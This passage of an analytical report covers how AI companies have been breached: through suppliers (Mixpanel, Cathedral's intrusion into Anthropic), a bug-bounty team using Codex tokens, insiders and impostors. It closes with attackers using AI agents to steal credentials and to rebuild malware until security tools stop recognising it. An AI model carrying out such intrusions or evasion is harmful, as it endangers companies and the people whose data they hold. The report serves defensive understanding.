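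Accounts differ on when the testing stopped. Tom's Hardware reports that the team filed its pull request before it disclosed the flaws to OpenAI, whereas The Indian Express reports that the researchers submitted their findings and then kept testing to see how far they could get. The order matters because OpenAI's original bounty rules required researchers to stop and report once they found other people's data.

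OpenAI paid the $6,500 bounty on 1 September but said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The Hacker News reports that OpenAI's bounty programme did not cover testing of the forum. OpenAI can invite people to attack its own systems, but its bounty rules don't give them permission to break into a server that another company runs. The Indian Express is therefore too generous in calling the whole operation an authorised test.

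OpenAI had good reason to exclude its suppliers' systems, since paying for attacks on them would encourage more. But a researcher who kept to the listed systems might never have found the token fault, because the tokens were on the forum's server. Criminals don't keep to such lists, but companies can reduce the gap between what criminals attack and what researchers test by arranging joint tests with their suppliers. Hacktron publicly thanked both companies for responding quickly, and the coverage mentions no complaint from Discourse.

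The bounty was small for access to a leading AI developer's code, even if OpenAI was paying for only one of the two flaws. On 3 November, OpenAI announced in a post that it would more than quadruple its rewards for critical findings and pay up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. The post appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026).

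## How do break-ins come through suppliers?

Hacktron got into OpenAI through a forum that another company hosted. AI developers depend on many outside suppliers. They buy software for payroll, recruiting and sales, use outside tools to measure how people use their websites, and build on free code that strangers maintain.

A supplier can expose a lab to attack in three ways. It may store the lab's data on its own servers, where a thief can take it without breaking into the lab's systems. It may hold a credential, such as a token, that opens some of those systems. Or it may write code that the lab runs, in which case a flaw or malicious change in the code can let an attacker in. One company can do all three. For example, a maker of sales software might store customer lists, hold a token for staff email and ask employees to install an app.

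### Data on a supplier's servers: Mixpanel

Mixpanel sells software that records how people use a website or app. In 2025 OpenAI was using it on platform.openai.com, the site for customers who connect their own programs to OpenAI's models through its API. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), hackers used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems and copied data about the users of several Mixpanel customers, including OpenAI.

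Mixpanel discovered the intruder on 9 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), though SiliconANGLE gives the date as 8 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating but didn't share the stolen dataset until 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. It can take time to work out what an intruder copied, so the gap of about two weeks doesn't prove that Mixpanel was slow. But it meant that the thief could write to the people in the dataset before OpenAI knew whom to warn.

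The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. OpenAI says the thief got no conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or session tokens, and it did not ask customers to change their passwords or keys. The most likely harm was phishing. Someone with this list could write to a developer by name, quote the correct organisation ID, and ask the developer to "confirm" an API key on a fake page.

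In the same notice, OpenAI stressed that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". That appears to be true, but customers had given their details to OpenAI, and OpenAI had decided what to share with Mixpanel. It explained that it used the software to understand how people used its product, but not why this required their names and email addresses. A company can often track which pages visitors open and where they give up by labelling each visitor with a random number. Such records would have been much less useful to a thief who stole them from the supplier.

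The notice at first listed only API users as victims. On 19 December OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the API site. OpenAI says it had told all of them individually at the start, but anyone relying on the public notice would have thought for three weeks that ChatGPT users were unaffected.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began reviewing its other suppliers and said it would raise its requirements for them. Dropping a supplier stops it from collecting more data but doesn't recover what a thief has already copied. Mixpanel says it has more than 29,000 customers, and SiliconANGLE could not establish which others the breach had affected. One break-in at a company like this can save a thief from having to attack many of its customers separately.

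### Credentials in a supplier's hands

A supplier that holds a credential can expose much more than the data on its own servers. Suppose a lab buys a program that schedules job interviews. The program reads the recruiters' calendars to find a free hour and posts reminders in Slack. Once an administrator at the lab approves both connections, the calendar service and Slack each issue a token, which the supplier stores so that its program can work without anyone logging in.

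An intruder who steals those tokens can use the connections without a password, much as Hacktron used an employee's link from Codex to GitHub. Sometimes a flaw in the program lets outsiders control what it fetches without stealing a token. If the administrator let the program read every Slack channel when it only needed to post reminders in one, the intruder can read every channel too.

A lab with many suppliers should expect break-ins at some of them, because each new supplier adds another chance of one. For example, if a lab had 100 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). With 20 suppliers, it would be about 18%. These figures are made up, and real suppliers differ in quality and often share components, so they are not an estimate for any actual lab.

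The harm from a break-in at a supplier depends on what data the supplier holds and which systems it can access, as well as on how weak its security is. A lab has a good deal of control over that data and access. When an intruder broke into Mixpanel, OpenAI found no sign that they had got beyond Mixpanel's own systems. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs therefore went too far when he told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with".

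### How Cathedral got into Anthropic

The most serious known break-in at a frontier developer through its business software became public on 26 October 2026, when the Washington Post reported that Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The Post's journalists had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

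Cathedral was a few months old. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded it to carry out offensive and defensive cyber operations for the US military. It was looking for flaws at Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme. Its researchers spent several days trying to get in through Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to the business software that Anthropic, like many other companies, uses for sales and administration.

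Cathedral used AI agents to look for flaws in that software, and in less than 12 hours they found some that gave access to Anthropic's internal data. They reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the Post's article, some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models.

The 12-hour figure in most headlines leaves out the days of failed attempts and is weak evidence of how much the agents contributed. TechRadar reports that people made the failed attempts and that the agents came in afterwards. If so, Cathedral switched from human researchers to agents at the same time as it switched from Anthropic's software to its suppliers'. The suppliers' software may have been easier to break into. Separating the two effects would require testing agents on Anthropic's own software and people on the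 suppliers', and the coverage describes no such comparison. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* cites security researchers who saw the break-in as a failure to take basic precautions with outside software rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

Cathedral told Anthropic and the makers of the software about the flaws in early October. For security reasons, nobody has published the makers' names or a technical description, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the agents moved between systems. The salaries and job offers may have been stored on a supplier's servers, as the OpenAI data was at Mixpanel. The Slack messages suggest that some of the software also had permission to read other systems. That would fit with the assessment Alex Stamos gave when the Post asked him, which pointed to the way companies connect outside apps to their own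 systems.

Keeping the products' names secret made sense while the flaws were open, because publishing them would have told criminals where to look. But many other companies use the same products, and their data may have been just as exposed. Now that the suppliers say they have fixed the flaws, naming the products would help those companies check for earlier intrusions.

Anthropic disconnected the affected services and informed federal officials. Inc. Russia reports that the company restored the services only after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security gave Anthropic credit for its response, but told TechRadar that someone independent should verify that the routes are closed. An independent check makes sense because a supplier that missed a flaw could also misjudge its own repair.

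### Where Anthropic and Cathedral disagree

The companies agree that Cathedral broke in through other companies' software, but disagree about how it behaved and how much the break-in matters. The table combines press reports of what each has said. A dash means the coverage gives no claim from Cathedral on that point.

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What Cathedral reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, Slack messages | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners |
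| What it did not reach | — | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code, model weights |
| Detection | — | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| Conduct | Kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice | Broke the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity |
| Importance | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Cathedral overstated the consequences for national security |

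The two descriptions of what Cathedral reached could both be accurate. Salaries and job offers are normally stored in HR systems, so Anthropic may have described the systems and Cathedral their contents. Cathedral's list sounds worse, but the coverage reports no denial of any item on it. The Slack messages matter most for national security, because valuable training methods can leak through chat. Anthropic's assurance about code and weights therefore doesn't show how serious the access was. That depends on which messages Cathedral could open, which neither company has published.

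The claims about Cathedral's conduct are also compatible, since an intruder can read very little and still leave steps out of its report. Any omission matters because the company cleaning up needs to know every account and system the intruder touched before it can be sure that no access remains. Anthropic's logs could show whether Cathedral left anything out, but the coverage doesn't mention any outsider who has examined them.

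Anthropic's statement about detection is harder to assess. Its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity, so it presumably missed the rest or flagged it too late. "The same day" could mean the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report, and the coverage gives no times. Infobae, a news site whose article is partly opinion, objects that detecting the agents did not stop them from reaching the salaries and transcripts. That is fair, but an alert is still very useful against a thief who plans to stay for months, because it limits how much the thief can copy. Anthropic also says it has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

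Stamos, who is head of security at the AI startup Cognition and used to run Stanford's internet observatory, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's request. He called the discovery a big one and described connections to third-party apps as a huge problem for every company. He also thought Anthropic could have done much better, according to Infobae. His view deserves more weight than either company's because he is the closest to an independent judge in the coverage, although it is unclear from the coverage whether he saw any of Anthropic's evidence.

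Infobae describes every AI lab as two companies. One builds the models and guards them closely, while the other pays salaries and chats on Slack with the same tools as any other business. It adds that the defenses around the models repelled the recent break-ins. The comparison is useful, but there is little evidence that those defenses were tested. Hacktron didn't try to reach OpenAI's weights, and none of the reports describes an attempt by Cathedral to get from the business systems to Anthropic's weights. Cathedral's days of failure do suggest that Anthropic's own software was the harder target, at least for that team in that time.

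### Cathedral's interests and the remark about China

Cathedral sells protection against the kind of attack it carried out, so an alarming report about a famous AI company is good advertising for it. The company had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. TechRadar mistakenly attributes that valuation to Anthropic. Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral.

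The advertising seems to have worked. In early November, about a week after the Post's article, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would work with its staff, using OpenAI's models to test the company's defences, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*. The decision is also a modest sign that people with security expertise took Cathedral's abilities seriously, though OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had no reason to mind Anthropic's embarrassment.

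Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, had been chief data officer at the Pentagon, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its AI. Cybersecitalia's *Cathedral, nasce la nuova rivale di Palantir per la difesa americana* relays a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Kliger was involved in that dispute. This is a reason to be careful with Cathedral's conclusions about Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the findings were wrong. Inc. Russia cites a source close to the company who says that Kliger, while at the Pentagon, took part in discussions about what would happen if a foreign state got hold of a leading lab's research. He may therefore have been concerned about this before he had a commercial reason to be.

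Anthropic had reason to play down the break-in because it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The news came only hours after it filed for the offering, according to TRT Haber.

In the most quoted comment on the case, an unnamed senior Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, then "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". According to Inc. Russia, the official compared Anthropic's technology to nuclear weapons in importance and was surprised at how quickly the researchers had reached Anthropic's data. Cathedral's report had been circulating in the government and had raised concerns there.

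TechRadar rightly objects that Cathedral, a startup built for offensive cyber operations, is hardly a bunch of kids. That barely weakens the official's argument, because China's intelligence services also employ specialists and have far more money than $160 million. The argument is weaker on what a state would gain, since Cathedral's route gave access to business records and chat but not to code or weights. The official is also not a neutral outsider, because the official's administration buys Cathedral's services and works with the company to simulate AI-related attacks.

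### Code that comes from outside

In the Cathedral case, the agents exploited flaws in finished products that Anthropic had bought. Labs also use smaller pieces of outside code, often free and open source, so anyone can read and reuse it. A programmer who needs to convert pictures or send data over the internet will usually install an existing package. That package depends on others, so a company can end up running code written by people its staff have never heard of. OpenAI's forum depended in this way on libheif, the picture library in the Hacktron case.

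libheif ran on Discourse's server, so Hacktron still needed the token fault to get into OpenAI. If OpenAI had run the forum on its own network, the same image could have given the attackers a foothold there. Paying a supplier to host a program can limit the damage from a flaw in the program's code, but it leaves the data and tokens with the supplier.

The libheif flaw was a mistake. A poisoned package contains code that someone added on purpose to harm its users. The attack usually goes like this:

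1. The attacker takes over the account of a programmer who maintains a popular package, or publishes a new package that looks useful.
2. The attacker releases a version that works normally but also contains the harmful code.
3. Developers install it. Often no person makes this decision, because a company's systems fetch the latest versions automatically when they assemble a program.
4. The code runs with the permissions of the machine it is on, and can copy any passwords, tokens or keys stored there.

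The package for Codex users that stole login tokens for a month worked this way. Its direct victims were developers using OpenAI's product, and Hackread did not report a break-in at OpenAI itself. The same method would work on a lab's engineers if they installed such a package, and their machines may hold tokens for the company's private code.

A company can lower the risk of installing a malicious software update by waiting, say, two weeks, in the hope that someone else will discover the malicious code first. But updates also fix flaws, and those flaws stay in the company's software while it waits. The company could install urgent security fixes immediately, but an attacker can label a malicious update as urgent too.

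Waiting to fix software flaws is becoming riskier because AI models are getting better at finding them. Anthropic uses its models to search other people's software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. From 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and less serious ones after 45 days, instead of 90 for both, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a fix is available, it will wait 30 days before releasing the full technical details, down from 45.

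Anthropic argues that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users for less time than it used to. This supports part of the official's remark about China. If Cathedral's agents could find the flaws in Anthropic's business software within hours, a state with comparable models might find them too. The argument doesn't show that any state did, and Anthropic has an interest in making it because the company makes the models in question.

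The shorter deadline gives the volunteers who maintain many open-source packages 30 days instead of 90 to check a serious report, write a repair and release it. Their users then have to install the repair before attackers study the published details. Help Net Security notes that some serious reports have remained unresolved after 90 days, so 30 days will be too short for some maintainers. Anthropic says it will include a suggested repair where possible and agree on a workable pace before sending a project many reports at once. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

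AI developers are also suppliers, so a break-in at one can expose its customers. Heath Mullins of the security company ExtraHop told TRT Haber that so many organisations have built their work around a few AI platforms that a breach at one becomes a problem for everyone who depends on it. An AI company may store a customer's conversations, hold access tokens for the customer's email and code, and supply a coding agent that runs on the customer's machines. A law firm that connects its documents to a chatbot trusts the chatbot's maker just as Anthropic trusted the makers of its sales software.

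## What can insiders and impostors do that hackers cannot?

Hacktron and Cathedral each had to find a flaw before they could read anything, whereas an insider already has access. A company's controls can check who a person is and whether they may open a file or a door, but not why they want to. If an engineer opens a design document on Monday to do her job and again on Tuesday to copy it for a competitor, the access log records both as authorised.

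Impostors get a similar advantage by deceiving an employee who already has access. The employee uses a genuine login on a work computer, so login checks accept the login. Insiders and impostors can also learn things that nobody has written down. An insider can leave a microphone in meetings where staff discuss plans and methods, and an impostor can ask questions there.

### The recorder in the conference room

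On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, for allegedly installing the recorder. OpenAI fired him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

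The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). The same model sells for $24 on Amazon. OpenAI nonetheless called the device sophisticated, and the modifications may justify that description. Prosecutors say Alfozan encrypted the card and blocked data from passing between the device and the television, as The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) reports. The television would then have supplied only power to the device.

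The room had no camera in late September, so there is no footage of the recorder being placed there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it. Being near the room is weak evidence by itself, since employees also walk past rooms they aren't authorized to use.

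The chatbot records are stronger evidence. Between 24 and 30 September, someone asked a chatbot how to build, hide and remotely operate an audio recorder. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* reports that some of the prompts contained the MAC address of the recorder OpenAI found. A MAC address identifies one piece of network hardware, so it ties the prompts to that device. The account was associated with Alfozan's wife, but according to the complaint, it shared several identifiers with his own.

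OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television, according to the complaint. Around the same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder with his wallet and identification in a bag he had left unattended elsewhere in the building. If the complaint is accurate about the prompts and the bag, the defence will find it hard to argue that the recorder belonged to someone else.

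Alfozan's position as an employee would have helped him well before the meetings began. Prosecutors say he asked an OpenAI productivity agent which meeting rooms the company's leaders used and where they met outside partners. An employee arranging a meeting might ask the same thing. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, identifies the agent as Codex. It says he also asked repeatedly about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he allegedly looked for internal Slack messages about the meeting. Alfozan only had to log in as himself to use Codex, whereas Hacktron had to break into a forum and copy an employee's token before it could question Codex as a member of staff.

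### What was on the recordings

In October OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. This may well be right, but it leaves out what people said in meetings. The complaint says these often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

OpenAI found no files on the recorder's memory card. Prosecutors later reported finding hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to a 23 November court filing described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of those covered "what may be trade secrets". Some had AI-generated transcripts, and Alfozan appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox.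 His phone held a photograph of what looked like a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. According to Antena 3, the recordings totalled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

The dates don't fit a single recorder installed on 28 September. Recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another device, or from the same one in an earlier position, and it is unclear from the coverage which. OpenAI quickly found the recorder behind the television, in what Antena 3 describes as a routine check. But if the prosecutors are right about the files, somebody had been recording meetings there for weeks before anyone noticed.

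### A spying case without a spying charge

Senior US officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security from the start. FBI director Kash Patel said Alfozan had hidden the recorder to capture conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". The indictment of 27 October makes a narrower charge, intercepting oral communications, and does not mention trade secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

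The difference is mostly in what he meant to do with the recordings. To prove trade secret theft, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the accused intended to benefit someone other than the secret's owner. For economic espionage, they must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. Secretly recording other people's conversations can be a crime even if the person recording never plays them to anyone.

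In a filing of 18 October, prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 this person wrote that the country needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. These messages would fit a plan to take secrets to a new employer, but also an ordinary, well-paid engineer with a job offer from home.

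At the detention hearing on 19 October, both sides argued over Alfozan's plane tickets. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly to Saudi* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that he had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself and his family for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and son left early, on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. His lawyers said he had bought the original tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the recorder, to spend about two months' paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. That timing makes it unlikely that he booked the trip because OpenAI had found the recorder. It is weaker evidence of whether he meant to leave with the recordings, because the files on his computer date from throughout September, and he may have begun recording before he bought the tickets.

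The defence offered about $1 million, nearly all the defendant's assets, and said he had lived in the US for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the next month. Judge Alex Tse asked whether the Saudi government might repay him if he fled, and kept him in custody.

Tse changed his mind on 24 November and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. By then another judge, Vince Chhabria, had questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail without evidence of a more serious crime. Prosecutors had also said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators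 had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and trade secret material on his computer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. That is hard to reconcile with dozens of meeting recordings sorted by date and renamed by content, if prosecutors have described the files correctly. But prosecutors have not publicly produced evidence that he gave a recording to anyone, and the way the files were organized doesn't show whom they were for.

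### Files taken from Google and xAI

Copying files usually leaves more traces than recording a meeting, but a company has to recognise them. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*. Prosecutors said he had moved files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China.

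According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. He took more than 500 files this way, many of them about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Security software that looks for copies of particular files may miss a new PDF with the same text, and engineers have plenty of innocent reasons to take notes. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google caught him only after he uploaded more files in December 2023, about 19 months later.

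Prosecutors later added economic espionage charges against Ding. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The convictions make his case much stronger evidence than Alfozan's that an engineer at an AI company can take its secrets to benefit people abroad.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made similar claims against Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, but in a civil suit. It alleged in August 2025 that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal system the month before, around the time he left for a job at OpenAI. If that is right, xAI noticed within weeks. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts issue such orders to prevent possible harm while a case continues, so the order did not establish that xAI's claims were true.

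The two cases also differ in who stood to gain. Prosecutors said Ding was helping companies in China, whereas xAI's suit concerned an engineer moving between two American competitors. Engineers in this field change jobs often, and they take what they remember with them. A company can forbid them to take files, but it is much harder to separate an engineer's general skill from a former employer's secrets.

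### A false spy chief with a genuine introduction

In November 2026 The Intercept revealed that three senior OpenAI national security officials had spent 17 minutes on a video call with two Russian pranksters. Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, who perform as Vovan and Lexus, had posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. Mint (2026) summarises the report, and OpenAI has confirmed the call.

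The pranksters, posing as Umerov, first approached a senior Ukrainian official in San Francisco. He believed the request was sincere and helped introduce them to OpenAI's national security team. If someone at OpenAI had checked the official's identity, the check would have succeeded, and he would have vouched honestly for a man he had misidentified. His introduction made the request more credible, although he apparently had no better proof of who was behind it than OpenAI did.

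The impostor posing as the Ukrainian official Umerov kept his camera off. Two of the three OpenAI officials, Sasha Baker and Caroline Zier, mentioned having met Umerov before, but neither seems to have realised that this was someone else. Having met him might have helped them recognise his face, but it may also have made them more comfortable with a call without video and less inclined to ask for proof of his identity.

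The pranksters drew out opinions and plans. The third official, Ben Crampton, acknowledged that some senior OpenAI leaders were reluctant to let the military use the company's technology for offensive purposes, but said the company wanted as deep a relationship with Ukraine as possible. The group discussed Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI model that finds and repairs software flaws, and possible work with the Ukrainian defence ministry. Russia would be interested in hearing how far OpenAI might go in helping Ukraine's armed forces and where its leaders disagreed, although none of this would help anyone copy a model.

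The pair have faced repeated accusations of links to Russian intelligence, though they deny that the Russian government pays them. They published a recording of the call on Rumble. OpenAI says it had started investigating the call weeks before The Intercept's article and had established that it was a prank. It has since taken steps to prevent a repeat, but has not said what they are or when the call took place.

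SweetSpecter, the suspected China-based group that emailed infected attachments to OpenAI's staff, apparently got much less far. OpenAI disclosed the attempt in October 2024, saying its security team had contacted the people it believed were targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes, Bloomberg reported. China's government has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking by organisations in the country.

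If OpenAI's account is right, a filter stopped SweetSpecter before any employee had to make a decision. A filter can check attachments for malicious code, but the person posing as Umerov needed only an introduction and a meeting, which are a normal part of a national security team's work.

### The cost of checking colleagues

Employers can check people's past jobs, debts, outside business and foreign contacts before hiring them and again when they move to more sensitive work. Such vetting would have turned up some of Alfozan's Saudi ties, because his online profile listed him as a partner at a Saudi venture capital firm and he had talked on a podcast about eventually returning home. But many immigrants have professional contacts in their country of birth, and most people with such contacts will never steal anything.

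Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal its secrets, and its vetting flags 80% of the thieves and 4% of everyone else. It will flag four thieves and about 200 innocent people, so about 98% of the people flagged will be innocent, and it will miss one thief. If the vetting relies heavily on nationality, the innocent people flagged will mostly be foreigners. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told The National that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything". But a foreign government can put pressure on a person through relatives at home, so a careful employer can't ignore foreign ties altogether. It can ask all staff in sensitive jobs the same questions, and follow up on behaviour such as hiding a business interest.

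A second safeguard is to require two people to approve an especially sensitive action, such as copying model weights. A lone insider then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. The rule slows work down, so companies can't apply it to every document. It also doesn't stop someone from planting a recorder in a meeting room, but companies can lock the room and search it regularly with little intrusion on staff privacy.

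Access logs are more intrusive. They rarely stop a theft by themselves, but they can reveal it and help investigators reconstruct it. A useful log records which files someone opened after entering an account, how many they copied and where the copies went. Software can then alert the security team if an engineer starts downloading far more than usual or downloads research unrelated to their work. Someone who takes a few files a week may still go unnoticed, and an engineer who has just changed projects may trigger a false alarm.

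The Alfozan case also shows how far such an investigation can reach. OpenAI says it used AI to identify the culprit. The evidence includes his questions to a work tool, camera footage from around the office and prompts from his wife's personal ChatGPT account. Few people would object to investigators using this evidence after someone had found a hidden microphone, but OpenAI's employees and their families may also use ChatGPT at home. The coverage does not say whether OpenAI examined the wife's account itself or investigators obtained the prompts through a court. Employees would reasonably want to know, because a company that can read private conversations to find a spy could also read them to find out who talks to journalists. ČT24 reports that OpenAI has recently dismissed three other employees whom it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information.

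Companies can reduce this downside by telling staff what they log and limiting who can search the logs. They can also require a written reason for opening one person's records, and log the searches too, since members of the security team are insiders with unusually wide access. Keeping the rules secret might make it harder for a thief to avoid detection, but other staff wouldn't know what their employer reads.

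Protection against impostors requires much less surveillance. In a call-back check, the person who receives a request contacts the supposed sender through a number or address obtained independently. OpenAI's staff could have called Umerov's office, using a number from an earlier dealing or from the Ukrainian embassy, and asked whether he had requested the meeting. Calling only the official in San Francisco would not have been enough, because he also believed the request. Asking the caller to turn on his camera would not have settled the matter either, because software can now imitate a face. A call-back check takes a few minutes and may feel rude when the other person is a foreign intelligence chief. Staff are more likely to do it if the company requires it for every such call, because then nobody has to decide whether a particular guest looks suspicious.

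## Do AI agents make AI companies easier to break into?

AI agents make many break-ins faster and cheaper, and they let people with little skill attempt them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, running programs, reading the results and choosing what to try next. There is little public evidence on whether agents can break into a company that watches its network closely and reacts quickly, so this is less certain.

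Government tests and the records of real attacks are better evidence than Hacktron's estimate that AI saved it months or Cathedral's 12 hours.

### Which parts of a break-in get faster

An intruder has to find a weakness, turn it into working access, and use that access to reach something worth taking. Agents can help with all three steps, but they may change the search for weaknesses the most. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Attackers can now cheaply use agents to read anyone's old code and try their forgotten web addresses. Leading AI companies already attracted skilled attackers, so for them the change probably matters most in neglected systems and at small suppliers.

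Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, used to require a specialist, but Claude did much of that work for Hacktron. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that exploits get too much attention. Anthropic sees a greater risk in attackers being able to carry out every stage of an attack faster and go after more targets.

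Its cases support this, especially for stolen credentials. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

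A suspected Russian espionage group used agents to stay hidden. The agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer recognised. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a malicious program, because the attacker has to write a new one, but agents can shorten that time considerably.

People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The attackers also needed luck, because an agent can test a million leaked passwords without finding one that still works and opens something useful. Anthropic picked its most notable cases for the report, and it sees only attackers who use its models. It also can't observe how long the same people would have needed without AI, so the report is stronger evidence of what attackers did than of how much AI helped them.

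US agencies describe a similar pattern. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that some intruders using it went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and rarely refuse requests presented as security testing. Restrictions on Claude or ChatGPT don't affect those users. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that two weeks later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said such programs change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target.

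It is unclear how often these attacks succeed. The security company CrowdStrike studied a Chinese espionage group that used the AI hacking tool ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both articles cite CrowdStrike, but their figures differ too much for either to be used as a success rate.

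### What the British tests measured

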